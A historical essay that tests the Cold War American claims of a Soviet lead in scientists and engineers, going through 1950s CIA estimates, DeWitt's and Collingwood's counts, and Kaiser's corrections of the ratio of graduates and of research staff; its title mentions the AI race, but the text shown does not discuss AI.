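# How reliable Cold War claims of a Soviet scientific manpower gap were, and what they imply for the AI race

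## What a manpower gap claim says and how to test one

A manpower gap claim is a claim that a rival country has, or will soon have, more trained scientists and engineers, and that this threatens national security. Americans made such claims about the Soviet Union for much of the Cold War. In a typical one from 1955, Allen Dulles, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that the Soviet Union would graduate 1,200,000 scientists and engineers between 1950 and 1960, and the United States only 900,000. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, repeated the figures, and by October the Wichita Eagle in Kansas had printed them in *Danger Signal* (1955).

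In 1950 American colleges, full of war veterans studying on government grants, graduated about twice as many physical scientists and engineers as Soviet ones did. By 1954 the Soviet class was larger, about 65,000 against 38,000, according to the CIA speech *Scientific Manpower Resources of the USSR* (1956). American alarm about Soviet manpower grew much stronger after October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1958 Congress passed the National Defense Education Act (NDEA), which paid for study in fields that Congress considered vital to defence. The President's Cabinet was still discussing the subject in 1960, when Robert Amory of the CIA presented charts of Soviet and American manpower, according to the minutes of the *Cabinet Meeting, May 12, 1960* (1960). American output of physics doctorates climbed steeply after Sputnik and then crashed around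 1970, a curve that the historian of science David Kaiser (2020), in a lecture at MIT, likened to a stock market bubble. Analysts went on comparing the two research workforces into the 1980s. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, outsiders could check far more of its record.

### The argument, step by step

Melvin Price, an Illinois congressman, put the whole argument into a two-page preface to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Engineering and Scientific Manpower in the United States, Western Europe and Soviet Russia* (1956). It runs like this:

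1. Someone counts the scientists and engineers in each country.
2. The rival's count is higher, or soon will be.
3. More scientists and engineers mean more national power.
4. The government must therefore act.

Price took the count and the comparison from Dulles, among others. He supported the link to power by pointing to a "startling correlation" between a nation's industrial strength and the size and quality of its trained manpower. He wanted a "crash program" of federal money for science departments, engineering schools and scholarships.

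Any one of these steps can fail even if the others are sound. Counting is easy to get wrong. The document Price was introducing dates the same 53,000 Soviet engineering graduates to 1954 on one page and to 1953 two pages later.

Accurate counts can also produce a misleading comparison. William Benton, a former senator, set America's 3 million college students against a "comparable" Soviet figure of 3,775,000, in an address that the CIA filed with *Letter to William Benton from Allen W. Dulles*. But 1,950,000 of the Soviet students attended tekhnikums, which the CIA's own analysts described as roughly equivalent to technical high schools, with some at junior college level. Benton's numbers may all have been right, but excluding the tekhnikum students reduces the Soviet total to 1,825,000 and turns the American deficit into a lead of more than a million.

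A manpower gap claim also depends on the assumption that more trained people give a country more power. Demitri Shimkin, an anthropologist at the US Department of Commerce, accepted in *Russia's Engineers* (1955) that the Soviet Union had trained scientists and engineers in large numbers, but he judged its actual effectiveness in scientific innovation "far lower" than those numbers might suggest. He blamed rigid industry and, above all, a Communist Party that needed its engineers but distrusted them, so that many fled from operations into administration or teaching.

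Even if the gap is real and dangerous, the proposed remedy may not fit it. Hardin, an Air Force personnel planner, pointed out in *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) that a scholarship awarded that year could not produce a working professional before 1962. If the danger lay in the next few years, relieving existing engineers of routine work would help sooner.

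An error in one step of the argument also does not make its conclusion false. Time magazine reported that Lee DuBridge, the president of the California Institute of Technology, agreed that the United States needed many more scientists and engineers but dismissed the Soviet lead in degrees with "So what?"

### Flow and stock

DuBridge's reason was that a country that has long neglected its technical strength has to train people fast to catch up. His argument depends on the difference between flow, the number of people who graduate in a year, and stock, the number alive or at work at a given time. Dulles's figures of 1,200,000 and 900,000 are flows added up over ten years.

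Take two invented countries. Country A has 1,000,000 engineers and graduates 50,000 a year. Country B has 600,000 engineers and graduates 80,000 a year. B is ahead by 60 percent on flow and behind by 40 percent on stock. Suppose that death and retirement remove 2 percent of each stock every year. Next year's stock S′ then depends on this year's stock S and this year's graduates G:

$$S' = 0.98\,S + G$$

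After one year A has 1,030,000 engineers and B has 668,000, so the difference has shrunk from 400,000 to 362,000. If nothing else changes, B passes A in the twelfth year. A politician in A can truthfully warn that B is training engineers much faster, and a politician in B can truthfully complain that B is far behind.

The number that matters depends on when the contest takes place. A's stock matters most for a war in three years, while B's flow is the better guide to an industrial rivalry over thirty years, provided that the flow lasts. Graduation rates often don't hold steady. The American figures fell by about half from 1950 to 1954 as the veterans left college, so a trend drawn from the 1950 peak made the American outlook seem very bleak.

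The real countries looked a good deal like the invented ones. The CIA's *Capabilities and Trends of Soviet Science and Technology* (1956), a secret estimate that drew on the military and civilian intelligence agencies, put the Soviet stock of living graduates in science and technology, including medicine and agriculture, at 1,690,000, against 1,970,000 in the United States. The Soviet flow of new graduates was larger in the physical sciences and engineering, where American colleges produced only slightly more than half as many as Soviet ones that year.

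But counting the graduates who were alive gave a different answer from counting those at work. Soviet graduates had less chance to leave for another profession, and the estimate put 1,360,000 of them in scientific and technical jobs, against 1,240,000 Americans, though the Americans were well ahead in research and teaching. The average quality of a stock of graduates also changes slowly. The CIA's analysts thought that Soviet teaching standards had been low until the early 1930s and had improved a great deal since, so the average Soviet engineer in 1956 was a poor guide to the quality of that year's graduates.

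### What a Soviet degree was

Comparing Soviet and American graduates requires knowing what each had done to graduate. Soviet pupils finished school in ten years, with about as many classroom hours as Americans had in twelve. They then competed by examination for places in some 800 higher educational institutions. Dulles (1956), in *The Economy and Scientific Manpower Resources of the Soviet Union*, divided the institutions that trained scientists and engineers into three types. About 180 specialised engineering and technical colleges taught single fields, such as machine building, for the ministries that sponsored them. Some 24 polytechnical institutes covered broader areas of engineering. The 33 universities taught fundamental science, and most of their graduates became teachers, while the better science students went into research.

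The first qualification in Soviet higher education was the diploma, which usually took four to five and a half years. Engineering students finished with a full-time diploma project lasting four to six months. The main American authority on this system was Nicholas DeWitt, a Soviet-trained engineer who had emigrated and worked at Harvard's Russian Research Center. He found that a Soviet chemical engineer received some 4,700 hours of instruction, about 15 percent of it political indoctrination, military training and physical training. The curriculum at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) took about 3,200 hours, including some 360 in the humanities and social sciences.

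The extra Soviet hours went into a narrower field, so they did not simply mean more education. In Kaiser's example, a metallurgy student would specialise in one of eleven branches of non-ferrous metallurgy. Opinions on the diploma's worth therefore varied a lot. The CIA's analysts judged it roughly equal to an average American bachelor of science degree. John Rettaliata, the president of the Illinois Institute of Technology, thought it went beyond the American master's degree in the major subject but did little to prepare anyone for civic life. DeWitt would equate a Soviet certificate with a particular American degree "only with reservations".

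The main Soviet research degree was the candidate of sciences (kandidat), which ranked above the diploma and below the doktor, a degree with no American equivalent. It took three years or more after the diploma and required a dissertation and knowledge of two foreign languages. The CIA rated it equal to an American PhD, or slightly below, in engineering and the physical sciences. In some of the biological sciences, especially agriculture, it looked closer to a master's degree. Comparing the total number of candidates in all fields with the number of American PhDs therefore mixes two levels of training.

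The Soviet state decided how many people studied each field and steered them with quotas, stipends that varied by field, draft exemptions and propaganda. It then directed their employment for at least three years after graduation. This is one reason the Soviet share of scientists and engineers was so high, and it also affected the numbers themselves. American forecasters used Soviet plan targets. The Joint Committee's study, for example, repeated a plan for 330,000 or even 370,000 graduates in all fields by 1956, up from 230,000 in 1954. Targets also put pressure on teachers. According to Kaiser, both DeWitt and Alexander Korol, another émigré engineer who studied Soviet education at MIT, suspected that institutions lowered their standards when a field seemed likely to miss its quota. Kaiser calls the evidence for this "a bit more spotty" than for their other cautions.

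Whether to include correspondence and evening students, who studied while keeping full-time jobs, makes the most practical difference to a count. Of the 230,000 Soviet graduates in 1954, 57,000 studied this way, so including them raises the total by a third. Most were outside engineering that year, so including them distorts engineering comparisons less. But their share of all enrolments rose from about a third in the early reports to more than half by 1960, and Kaiser cites ratios of 80 correspondence students to one instructor, even in organic chemistry. The United States had three times as many people in higher education as the Soviet Union if only full-time students are counted, but only a third more if part-time students are included.

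### Accuracy, comparability and relevance

A manpower gap claim can be put to three tests. The first is accuracy, or whether the count is right. Getting the Soviet count right was easier than one might expect. The CIA worked from published Soviet yearbooks up to 1940 and from journals and newspapers after the war, when official figures became scarce. It had one very good check, because the German army had captured a copy of the classified Soviet economic plan for 1941, and the plan's manpower figures agreed well with those already printed in Soviet publications. Time reported that DeWitt also used the accounts of refugees and foreign observers.

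The CIA believed its personnel numbers were correct to within 10 percent. That margin is respectable, but the Soviet lead in employed graduates was about the same size, so the lead could have been zero. Forecasts need a separate check. Dulles's totals for 1950 to 1960 were partly forecasts, because he gave them when about half of the decade was still to come.

The test of comparability is whether a claim counts the same kinds of people on both sides. The closing survey of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fails it. The survey puts the Soviet total at 890,000 engineers and scientists and the American total at 710,000 to 760,000. The Soviet figure includes 190,000 agricultural specialists, whom the same document, two pages earlier, calls simply "scientists". Without them the Soviet total is 700,000, slightly below the American one. The American total also contains some agricultural scientists,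 so removing every Soviet one overcorrects. Labels can also change as figures are reused. The people whom Strauss, quoting Dulles, called scientists and engineers had become graduates "in the basic physical sciences" by the time Price used the figures.

American categories were no more precise. Hardin noted that the census found far more "engineers" than the engineering schools could plausibly have produced, because people in sales or management also used the title. The CIA thought that many Soviet graduates did technical work that people without degrees did in the United States, so counting only degree holders leaves those Americans out.

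A count is relevant if it predicts the capability at issue, so testing its relevance requires specifying that capability. DeWitt thought Soviet training suited an economy that grew by applying technology others had already invented and tested. If so, a large number of diplomas might predict steel output quite well and original discoveries badly. The CIA warned in its estimate that personnel statistics "are not by themselves accurate measures" of scientific and technological strength, and listed factors they miss, such as the supply of technicians and the general level of the economy.

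A test of relevance can raise an estimate of a rival's strength as well as lower it. The CIA estimated that the Soviet research effort, measured in working hours, was about half the American one, but noted that Soviet researchers concentrated on heavy industry and weapons while a large part of American research served consumer goods. The lower count might therefore understate Soviet military strength, and the analysts said that existing studies could not determine by how much. Alan Waterman, the director of the National Science Foundation, preferred to judge by results, among them Soviet nuclear weapons and a jet engine that in 1951 was better than any American one.

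### Did the decision follow from the count?

The fourth question is whether the claim influenced policy, which is separate from whether it was true. A government can act because of a count, or it can cite the count to support something it already wanted. Dates help distinguish the two, since a proposal older than the statistic did not come from it. Other useful evidence is whether the size of the programme bore any relation to the size of the gap, and whether the programme's supporters changed their minds when someone corrected the figures. None of this is conclusive, since people often commission a study because they already suspect, correctly, that something is wrong.

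Price is an example of how mixed the motives could be. In his preface he puts the Soviet threat first, but he also complains about declining interest in mathematics among American high-school students and about newspaper columns full of unfilled technical jobs. In his letter of February 1956 asking the committee to publish the study, he wrote that he had started it because a shortage of trained people was slowing the American atomic programme and other defence work. The letter does not mention the Soviet Union.

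## Counts of Soviet and American degrees in the 1950s

Harris Collingwood, of the Library of Congress staff, compiled the study that Price introduced for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. For the Soviet Union, he relied heavily on Nicholas DeWitt, whose first book, *Soviet Professional Manpower*, the National Science Foundation had published the previous summer. Collingwood filled the gaps from trade magazines, newspapers and the London Times Educational Supplement. He printed two tables of Soviet colleges from different sources and wrote that he had not tried to reconcile them.

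He opened by reporting that Soviet institutions were graduating about two and a half times as many engineers as American ones. His own figures give roughly this ratio. In 1954 Soviet colleges graduated 53,000 engineers and American colleges 22,329, or 2.4 to 1. For 1955 he had an estimate of 63,000 Soviet engineers against 22,589 Americans, or 2.8 to 1.

Alexander Korol's *Soviet Education for Science and Technology* appeared in October 1957, two weeks after Sputnik. DeWitt's second book, the National Research Council's *Education and Professional Employment in the U.S.S.R* (1961), took three years of research and drew on observations by visitors to the Soviet Union, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Research Associate Makes Report on Soviet* (1960). In *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, Kaiser (2012) treats DeWitt's two books and Korol's as the major reports of the period, and says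 the CIA secretly funded the research centres where both men worked.

Korol and DeWitt both warned that Soviet and American degrees were not equivalent, that standards at some Soviet institutions were doubtful, and above all that correspondence students swelled the totals. Korol refused to set Soviet and American enrolments side by side, to avoid "unwarranted implications". DeWitt printed comparative tables, but only after explaining the caveats at length, and added an appendix on the "perplexities and pitfalls" of Soviet education statistics. Korol's choice looks wiser in hindsight, since officials and journalists quoted DeWitt's ratio without the appendix. But readers who wanted a comparison and had only Korol's book would have made their own, probably a worse one.

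DeWitt was less guarded in speech than in his books. In November 1957 he told a conference in Chicago that Sputnik had shown the superiority of Soviet accomplishments in scientific training, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sputnik Called Proof Of Russian Advances* (1957). In 1960 he described the Soviet Union as "way above" the United States in training engineers. He shared the alarm that others drew from his work, and he thought it was compatible with his caveats.

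### Checking the arithmetic

DeWitt's engineering figures pass an internal check. He put the Soviet stock of engineers at 428,000 in 1950 and 541,000 in 1954. The graduating classes in between were about 30,000, 30,000, 40,000 and 53,000. Suppose again that death and retirement remove 2 percent of the stock each year, so that S′ = 0.98S + G. Starting from 428,000, four rounds of this give:

$$449{,}000 \to 470{,}000 \to 501{,}000 \to 544{,}000$$

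The result is within 1 percent of DeWitt's 541,000. The 2 percent is a guess, and DeWitt may have derived one series from the other, so the agreement shows only that the figures are consistent. But if the graduation figures had been inflated, the stock would normally be too small to match them, and there is no sign of that here.

The estimate of 63,000 graduates for 1955 is less reliable. It rested on reports that Soviet colleges had admitted more than 70,000 first-year engineering students in 1950. Collingwood reported elsewhere that over three quarters of Soviet entrants finished their courses. If three quarters of 70,000 entrants finished, there would be about 53,000 graduates. Reaching 63,000 would require nine in ten to finish.

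Collingwood's arithmetic is much worse than DeWitt's. In his closing survey he claimed that Soviet colleges had produced 104,000 engineers and scientists in 1954, about 7,000 more than the United States and Western Europe combined, but the parts of his Soviet total add up to 103,000. His Western total is also 1,000 too high, because he added 22,329 and 27,933 and got 51,262. The two errors happen to cancel, so the Soviet lead is 7,236 with or without them.

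The main problem with Collingwood's count of 104,000 Soviet engineers and scientists is which fields it covers. It includes 24,000 graduates in health and medicine, although he excluded that field on the study's third page and the Western total has no such graduates. It also includes 8,000 graduates in "socioeconomic" subjects, which he described in one place as physical and biological sciences and mathematics and in another, correctly, as social sciences. DeWitt's classification put the universities, where Soviet students learned physics and chemistry, under "educational", and Collingwood left out that whole category, so his count includes almost no university scientists.

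The CIA put the number of Soviet graduates in engineering and the physical sciences in 1954 at 65,000. If that figure includes the same 53,000 engineers, about 12,000 were physical scientists. Adding Collingwood's 18,000 agricultural graduates gives a rough Soviet total of 83,000, not counting biologists. The correct total for the United States and Western Europe was 95,764, so the Soviet Union would have needed almost 13,000 new biologists that year to stay ahead.

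Collingwood gave the United States one engineering student for every 974,000 people and the Soviet Union one for every 725,000. Both figures are wrong by a factor of a thousand, since 152 million Americans and 156,000 engineering students make one for every 974 people. Like Benton, he also added pupils at Soviet technical secondary schools to the university students. This gave him 3,190,000 Soviet students against 2,794,708 in the United States and Western Europe, though he said he was not weighing the abilities of the 1,790,000 added pupils.

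### What Dulles was forecasting

At Columbia University's commencement in June 1955, Dulles forecast 1,200,000 Soviet and 900,000 American graduates over the decade, or averages of 120,000 and 90,000 a year. Price's label for them, "the basic physical sciences", cannot be right, because the Soviet Union was producing about 12,000 physical scientists a year, a tenth of the number the forecast implies.

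The forecast makes sense if it covers far more fields. Collingwood's table for 1954 lists 95,000 Soviet graduates in engineering, agriculture and health, and adding the 12,000 physical scientists gives 107,000. The American total on the same basis, with all the natural sciences, was about 77,000. At the end of the decade, The Harvard Crimson's *De Witt Discusses Russian Lead* gave DeWitt's annual figures as 190,000 Soviet and 90,000 American professionals in "engineering, science, and applied science". A straight line from 107,000 in 1954 to 190,000 in 1960 passes 120,000 in 1955, the middle of Dulles's decade, so an average of 120,000 a year was plausible.

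This comparison can check only the order of magnitude, because the two Soviet figures may not cover the same fields and the later one probably includes part-time students. Still, Dulles seems to have forecast a very broad category fairly well. Price then mistakenly applied Dulles's number to a narrower category.

### "Two to three times"

The standard claim became that the Soviet Union was graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States, and congressional testimony and newspapers repeated it without any of DeWitt's caveats. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Kaiser reduced the claim to four ratios that show where the lead came from.

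Two of them are the American leads in enrolment, 3 to 1 for full-time students and 4 to 3 with part-time students included. The other two are shares. Nearly three quarters of Soviet students were in science and engineering, against about a quarter of Americans. Multiplying enrolment by share gives the number of students in science and engineering, and with everyone included the Soviet lead is

$$\frac{3 \times 0.75}{4 \times 0.25} = 2.25$$

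That is the famous ratio. With full-time students only, the same shares give

$$\frac{1 \times 0.75}{3 \times 0.25} = 1$$

On this calculation the whole Soviet lead consisted of people studying by post or at night.

The second result assumes that full-time Soviet students chose science and engineering as often as part-time students did. The evidence for the mid-1950s is against this, since most of the 57,000 Soviet extension graduates of 1954 were in fields other than engineering, agriculture and health. If part-time students were less likely than average to choose technical fields, full-time students were more likely to, and the Soviet Union was ahead even among full-time students.

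The calculation also fits 1960 better than 1955, which matters because the ratio was already in circulation in 1955. Let the American total be 12. Kaiser's enrolment ratios then make the Soviet total 9 and the Soviet full-time total 4, so five Soviet students in nine were part-time. That matches the share of more than half that DeWitt and Korol's successive reports had reached by 1960. In the first reports the share was about a third. Taking a third of 9 away leaves 6 full-time students, and the Soviet lead among them becomes

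$$\frac{6 \times 0.75}{12 \times 0.25} = 1.5$$

Collingwood's enrolment figures also show an American lead. In 1954 the United States had 2,499,750 students, 2.3 times the Soviet Union's 1,087,000 regular students and 1.4 times its total of 1,732,000 with extension students.

Comparing enrolments overstates American output of graduates relative to Soviet output, because Soviet students were more likely to finish. Over three quarters of Soviet entrants graduated, compared with barely 40 percent of the able American high-school graduates who entered college.

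Part-time study accounts for all of the Soviet lead in Kaiser's figures for about 1960, but for much less of it in 1955, when Dulles made his forecast and DeWitt's first book came out.

### Which fields to count

Kaiser also found that DeWitt's data supported "two to three times" only if one combined engineering, agriculture and health and left out science and mathematics. Counting science and mathematics instead of agriculture and health cut the Soviet advantage by a factor of ten. In physics, usually hailed as the most important field, the United States led by 2 to 1, and later assessments confirmed this.

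The factor of ten must refer to the margin, because dividing the ratio by ten would put the United States far ahead. A Soviet lead of 2.25 to 1 is a margin of 125 percent, and a tenth of that margin is 12.5 percent, or a lead of about 1.13 to 1.

The 1954 figures can be used to test the claims of a manpower gap. The table below uses Collingwood's numbers, except for one row taken from the CIA speech and the figure of 12,000 Soviet physical scientists, which is inferred from that speech.

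| Graduates counted, 1954 | Soviet Union | United States | Soviet graduates per American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 53,000 | 22,329 | 2.4 |
| Engineering, agriculture and health | 95,000 | 53,777 | 1.8 |
| Engineering and physical sciences (CIA) | 65,000 | 38,000 | 1.7 |
| Engineering, agriculture, health and natural sciences | at least 107,000 | about 77,000 | at least 1.4 |
| All fields, without Soviet extension students | 173,000 | 358,699 | 0.5 |

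Counting different fields changes the size of the Soviet lead in 1954, but does not cut it tenfold. Kaiser's preferred basis, which leaves out agriculture and health and includes the sciences, gives at least 65,000 Soviet graduates against about 45,700 Americans, a lead of 42 percent. That is roughly half the lead for engineering, agriculture and health, and about a third of the lead for engineers alone. Kaiser's correction may well hold for DeWitt's 1961 data, but it does not carry over to 1954.

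The row for graduates in all fields is less reliable than the others. On Collingwood's figures, the United States produced 56 percent more graduates than the Soviet Union, even with extension students included. The CIA speaker put the American lead at only 10 percent. The two sources counted different sets of degrees, which affects any statement about the share of students in science but not the counts of engineers.

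DeWitt's 1961 book raises a harder problem for Kaiser's reading because, according to the Crimson's summary, its count includes science. The National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, reported 37,808 American first degrees in engineering for 1960, 16,057 in the physical sciences, 11,437 in mathematics and 24,141 in the life sciences. The total, 89,443, is very close to DeWitt's 90,000. This could be a coincidence, but the simplest explanation is that DeWitt's American figure included science and mathematics. If his Soviet figure covered the same fields, then the 2.1 to 1 lead did not depend on leaving science out, and Kaiser's account of that ratio is wrong.

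Kaiser's description fits DeWitt's first book better. The 1954 table, whose Soviet figures come from that book, lists engineering, agriculture and health separately but puts the sciences under "all other fields" along with teaching. Anyone who added up only the three separate lines would have left out every physicist without noticing. The classification may have hidden Soviet science graduates, but it hid American ones too. The CIA's totals imply that there were more American graduates in the physical sciences, about 15,700 against 12,000 Soviet ones, which is consistent with the American lead in physics.

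Some of these categories covered different mixes of occupations in the two countries. The totals for health were nearly equal, at 24,000 Soviet and 23,616 American graduates, yet Time, summarising DeWitt, reported that the Soviet Union was training three times as many physicians. Both can be true only if at least about two thirds of the American health graduates were not physicians.

### What the graduates knew and where they went

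Even counts limited to the right fields don't show whether Soviet and American graduates were equally well trained. DeWitt's evidence is mixed. A Soviet university student of chemistry spent at least a third more time on chemistry than an American one, but the textbooks left out some recent theory in quantum mechanics, molecular structure and nuclear chemistry. Soviet teachers of engineering and physical science had about two thirds more students than their American counterparts and spent about twice as many hours teaching them. Committees wrote many of the textbooks, because a professor who wrote one alone risked severe criticism and sometimes much worse.

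Soviet admission standards varied by location. Many institutions had three or four applicants for each place in 1954, and some had between five and twelve, especially in the big cities and in subjects such as aviation and mining. Some small provincial colleges had more places than applicants. A single national total combines the best engineering students in Moscow with those a provincial institute accepted to fill its places. American totals have the same defect, though DeWitt and Korol suspected that quotas made it worse in the Soviet ones.

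DeWitt and Korol also pointed out that many Soviet engineers worked in administration and never did any research or development. This is a fair caution, but it applies to American engineers too. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy reproduced a 1946 survey of American mechanical engineers, in which 34 percent worked in administration and management, 39 percent in design, development and research, and 6 percent in sales. A comparison that excludes administrators from the Soviet count should also exclude them from the American count.

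The case for a smaller gap is weakest in its count of American science graduates. Of 635,000 living Americans with a science degree, only 200,000 worked as scientists, not counting teachers and doctors. The same source estimated that American colleges would produce 137,000 science graduates between 1953 and 1957 and that 40,000 of them, or 29 percent, would join the scientific workforce. The Soviet state, which chose graduates' first jobs, assigned about 29 percent of its university science graduates to teach in the upper grades of secondary schools and left a much larger share for other scientific work.

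Kaiser was right to add science degrees to both sides when correcting the count of degrees. But the corrected count overstates the American position in new working scientists, because most of the Americans it adds went on to do something else.

### The lead in engineers

The Soviet lead in new engineers was real. The 53,000 Soviet engineers who graduated in 1954 had all studied full-time, so the lead does not depend on correspondence students. Nor does it depend on agriculture, health or the labelling of science. Both countries' figures count first degrees. A Soviet engineering degree was narrower than an American one but took longer, and nobody in these sources thought it was worth less than half as much.

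1954 was close to the most misleading year for judging the size of the Soviet lead, because it made the lead look unusually large. In 1950, American colleges graduated 52,000 engineers and Soviet colleges about 30,000. Four years later the positions had reversed. From 1950 to 1955 as a whole, Soviet colleges graduated about 245,000 engineers and American colleges 193,000, a Soviet lead of 27 percent.

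Enrolment figures from the same study also suggested that the American slump would not last. Around 1952 the Soviet Union had 266,000 engineering students and the United States had 156,000, a ratio of 1.7 to 1, well below the ratio of graduates two years later. Collingwood printed a forecast of 38,000 American engineering graduates for 1960, which he treated as the most optimistic prospect. The actual number was 37,808.

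Soviet colleges kept growing as well. DeWitt expected engineers to make up 40 percent of Soviet graduates by 1965, against 10 percent of American ones, according to The Harvard Crimson. If Kaiser's 4 to 3 for total enrolment also held for graduates, those shares would give

$$\frac{3 \times 0.40}{4 \times 0.10} = 3$$

engineers trained in the Soviet Union for each one in the United States, with part-time students included. Counting full-time students only brings it down to 1.3, if their shares were the same. The American recovery was genuine and so was the continued Soviet lead, but by 1960 the size of that lead depended largely on what an engineer trained by correspondence could do.

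Part of the Soviet advantage came from women, who made up about 20 percent of Soviet engineers in 1952 but only 65 of the 22,329 Americans who took engineering degrees in 1954. The United States could have narrowed the gap considerably by admitting more of its female high-school graduates to engineering schools and hiring them as engineers. Price does not propose this in his preface. He asks for scholarships for "well-qualified high-school boys and girls" but does not discuss why so few girls became engineers.

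The Soviet Union and the United States had roughly equal numbers of engineers in 1954, with 541,000 in the Soviet Union and 500,000 to 535,000 in the United States. DeWitt described the overall position in specialised fields as "close equivalence" or perhaps a slight Soviet lead. He added that the Soviet labour force outside agriculture was about a third smaller than the American one, so the Soviet Union had about 50 percent more engineers per non-farm worker.

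Collingwood's own introduction supports the CIA's explanation for the Soviet lead in diplomas, which is that in the United States people without degrees did many of the same jobs. One can also take the lead as a sign of a highly technical economy. But if the CIA was right, some of it made up for a lack of skilled foremen and technicians, and a Soviet planner looking at the same tables could reasonably have worried about an American lead.

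## Counts of people working in research, 1950s to 1980s

Most engineers in both the Soviet Union and the United States never did research. When American intelligence analysts of the 1950s counted only researchers, they found the United States well ahead. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955) estimated that about 100,000 Soviet scientists worked in research and development (R and D), roughly half the American number. The CIA finished it on 17 May, a few weeks before Dulles forecast at Columbia that the Soviet Union would lead in graduates.

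The document was a National Intelligence Estimate, a secret assessment that the CIA prepared with other intelligence agencies. Over the next year and a half, CIA officials produced three more sets of figures. Dulles gave one to the Industrial Associates of the California Institute of Technology in January 1956. A CIA speaker gave the Council on Foreign Relations another on 29 March 1956, which credited the United States and the Soviet Union with about 1.2 million scientific and technical personnel each. The last was in the secret estimate of October 1956.

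| Source (Soviet figure first) | Graduates in technical jobs | In research or teaching | In research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, May 1955 | 1,240,000 and about the same | 175,000 and 265,000 | 100,000 and about 200,000 |
| Dulles, January 1956 | roughly equal | 175,000 and 265,000 | 120,000 and perhaps 210,000 |
| CIA, March 1956 | 1.2 million each | 175,000 and 265,000 | 120,000 and about 210,000 |
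| CIA, October 1956 | 1,360,000 and 1,240,000 | 190,000 and 280,000 | 125,000 and about 250,000, full-time equivalent |

The CIA's 10 percent margin of error, which could erase the Soviet lead in employed graduates, is far too small to erase the American lead in people working in research. Even if the Soviet figure of 120,000 were raised by a tenth and the American figure of 210,000 cut by a tenth, the United States would still lead by 189,000 to 132,000.

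The American lead was largest in the physical sciences and engineering, the fields that worried Americans most. According to the CIA's October estimate, the Soviet Union employed more graduates in these fields, 765,000 against 590,000. But only 90,000 of the Soviet graduates (12 percent) did research or taught, compared with 225,000 of the Americans (38 percent). Most of the other Soviet graduates seem to have done engineering work in industry, including testing, inspection and maintenance.

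The analysts wrote that the number of graduates in technical jobs "may be misleading as a measure of relative scientific and technical strength". Leaving out Americans who did technical work without degrees made the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. Comparing research totals had the opposite effect, because a larger share of Soviet research was for weapons and a smaller share was for consumers.

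The argument about consumer goods has some merit. A *National Intelligence Estimate* for 1958 to 1963, since published by the State Department, estimated that the Soviet Union spent about as much on defence as the United States, measured in dollars, with an economy about 40 percent as large. The CIA's *Soviet Science and Technology* (July 1959) estimated that about two thirds of the Soviet research effort served military or related purposes.

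If Soviet research was half the size of American research and two thirds of it was military, the two countries would have done equal amounts of military research if a third of American research was military. The American share was probably higher, because the federal government paid for about half of American research in 1955, most of it for defence. So Soviet concentration on weapons narrowed the gap in military research but probably did not close it.

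### How much research a teacher did

The October estimate's figure of 125,000 is a full-time equivalent, so it depends on how much of a Soviet professor's week was counted as research. The estimate doesn't state the rule for this, but readers can work it out from the other numbers it gives.

The CIA estimated that about a tenth of Soviet scientists worked in the academies of sciences, two fifths in ministry institutes and nearly half in higher education. Applied to 190,000 people, those shares give about 19,000, 76,000 and 95,000. The CIA also estimated how research effort was divided, with 15 percent in the academies, 60 percent in the ministries and 25 percent in higher education. Applied to 125,000, those shares give about 19,000, 75,000 and 31,000.

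The academies and ministries have the same numbers both ways, so the analysts must have counted everyone there as a full-time researcher. In higher education, 95,000 teachers became 31,000 researchers, or about a third of a researcher each:

$$19{,}000 + 76{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 95{,}000 \approx 127{,}000$$

This probably also explains why the Soviet total rose from 100,000 in May 1955 to 120,000 the following January, while the number in research or teaching stayed at 175,000. The 100,000 figure left out people who mainly taught, and adding a third of their time gives roughly 120,000.

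A third may be too low or too high. Dulles said Soviet critics had recently complained that higher education did too little useful research, which suggests that a third was not far too low. If Soviet teachers had spent half their time on research, the total would have been 142,500, still well under 60 percent of the American effort. The American lead in the 1950s therefore does not depend on the conversion, though the conversion mattered much more in later decades, when the two countries were closer.

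### What officials said in public

Officials acknowledged the American lead in research but gave it little emphasis. Dulles stated it outright in January 1956, nine months before the secret estimate of October, but left it out of the nine points that closed his speech. In those points he said that the two countries' pools of highly trained scientists and engineers were about equal, and that in a few years the Soviet Union might attain "a decisive advantage in total numbers". The CIA's speaker in March gave the research figures in one sentence, spent far longer on graduation rates, and described the two countries as running a race.

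The figures that Dulles and the CIA speaker used in public closely match the secret ones, so their claims were selective but not false. Whether the selection was misleading depends on how well graduation rates predicted future research.

Dulles's own numbers suggest that graduate counts were a poor guide to how many people worked in research or teaching, at least in the short run. He said Soviet colleges were producing 130,000 science and engineering graduates a year, 80 percent more than the 72,000 in the United States. But only 14 percent of Soviet scientific graduates in technical jobs did research or taught, compared with 23 percent of Americans. If new graduates followed the same pattern, about 18,000 in the Soviet Union and 16,000 in the United States would enter research or teaching each year. If the Soviet Union started with 190,000 people in this work and the United States with 280,000,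 and 2 percent of each group died or retired every year, the Soviet Union would take 33 years to catch up.

It caught up much sooner because the pattern changed. The official Soviet total of "scientific workers", a category covering researchers and university teachers, was about 224,000 in 1955. By 1970 it had reached 927,700, according to the Marxists Internet Archive's *Number of Scientists*, which reproduces the Soviet series. That is growth of nearly 10 percent a year.

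Some of this was foreseeable in 1956. According to the October estimate, the number of Soviet candidate degrees awarded each year had more than doubled since 1950, while the number of American doctorates had stayed about the same. The Soviet state presumably meant to employ the extra research students it was training. Dulles was therefore right to worry about the long run, although "a few years" was too short and graduation totals were the wrong evidence.

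President Dwight Eisenhower made the claim to a much larger audience on 13 November 1957, five weeks after Sputnik. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People on "Our Future Security"* (1957), he said that the Soviet Union had more scientists and engineers combined than the United States and was producing them much faster. He added that Americans could no longer assume that lower quality offset the Soviet numbers.

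For the same year, the CIA's *Long-Range Capabilities of the Soviet Union in Major Scientific Fields 1957-67* (1959) gives 780,700 engineers in the Soviet Union and 480,000 in the United States. It gives about 121,000 physical and biological scientists in the Soviet Union and 240,000 in the United States. Eisenhower's statement was true of scientists and engineers combined, where the Soviet Union led by 25 percent, but the United States had about twice as many scientists.

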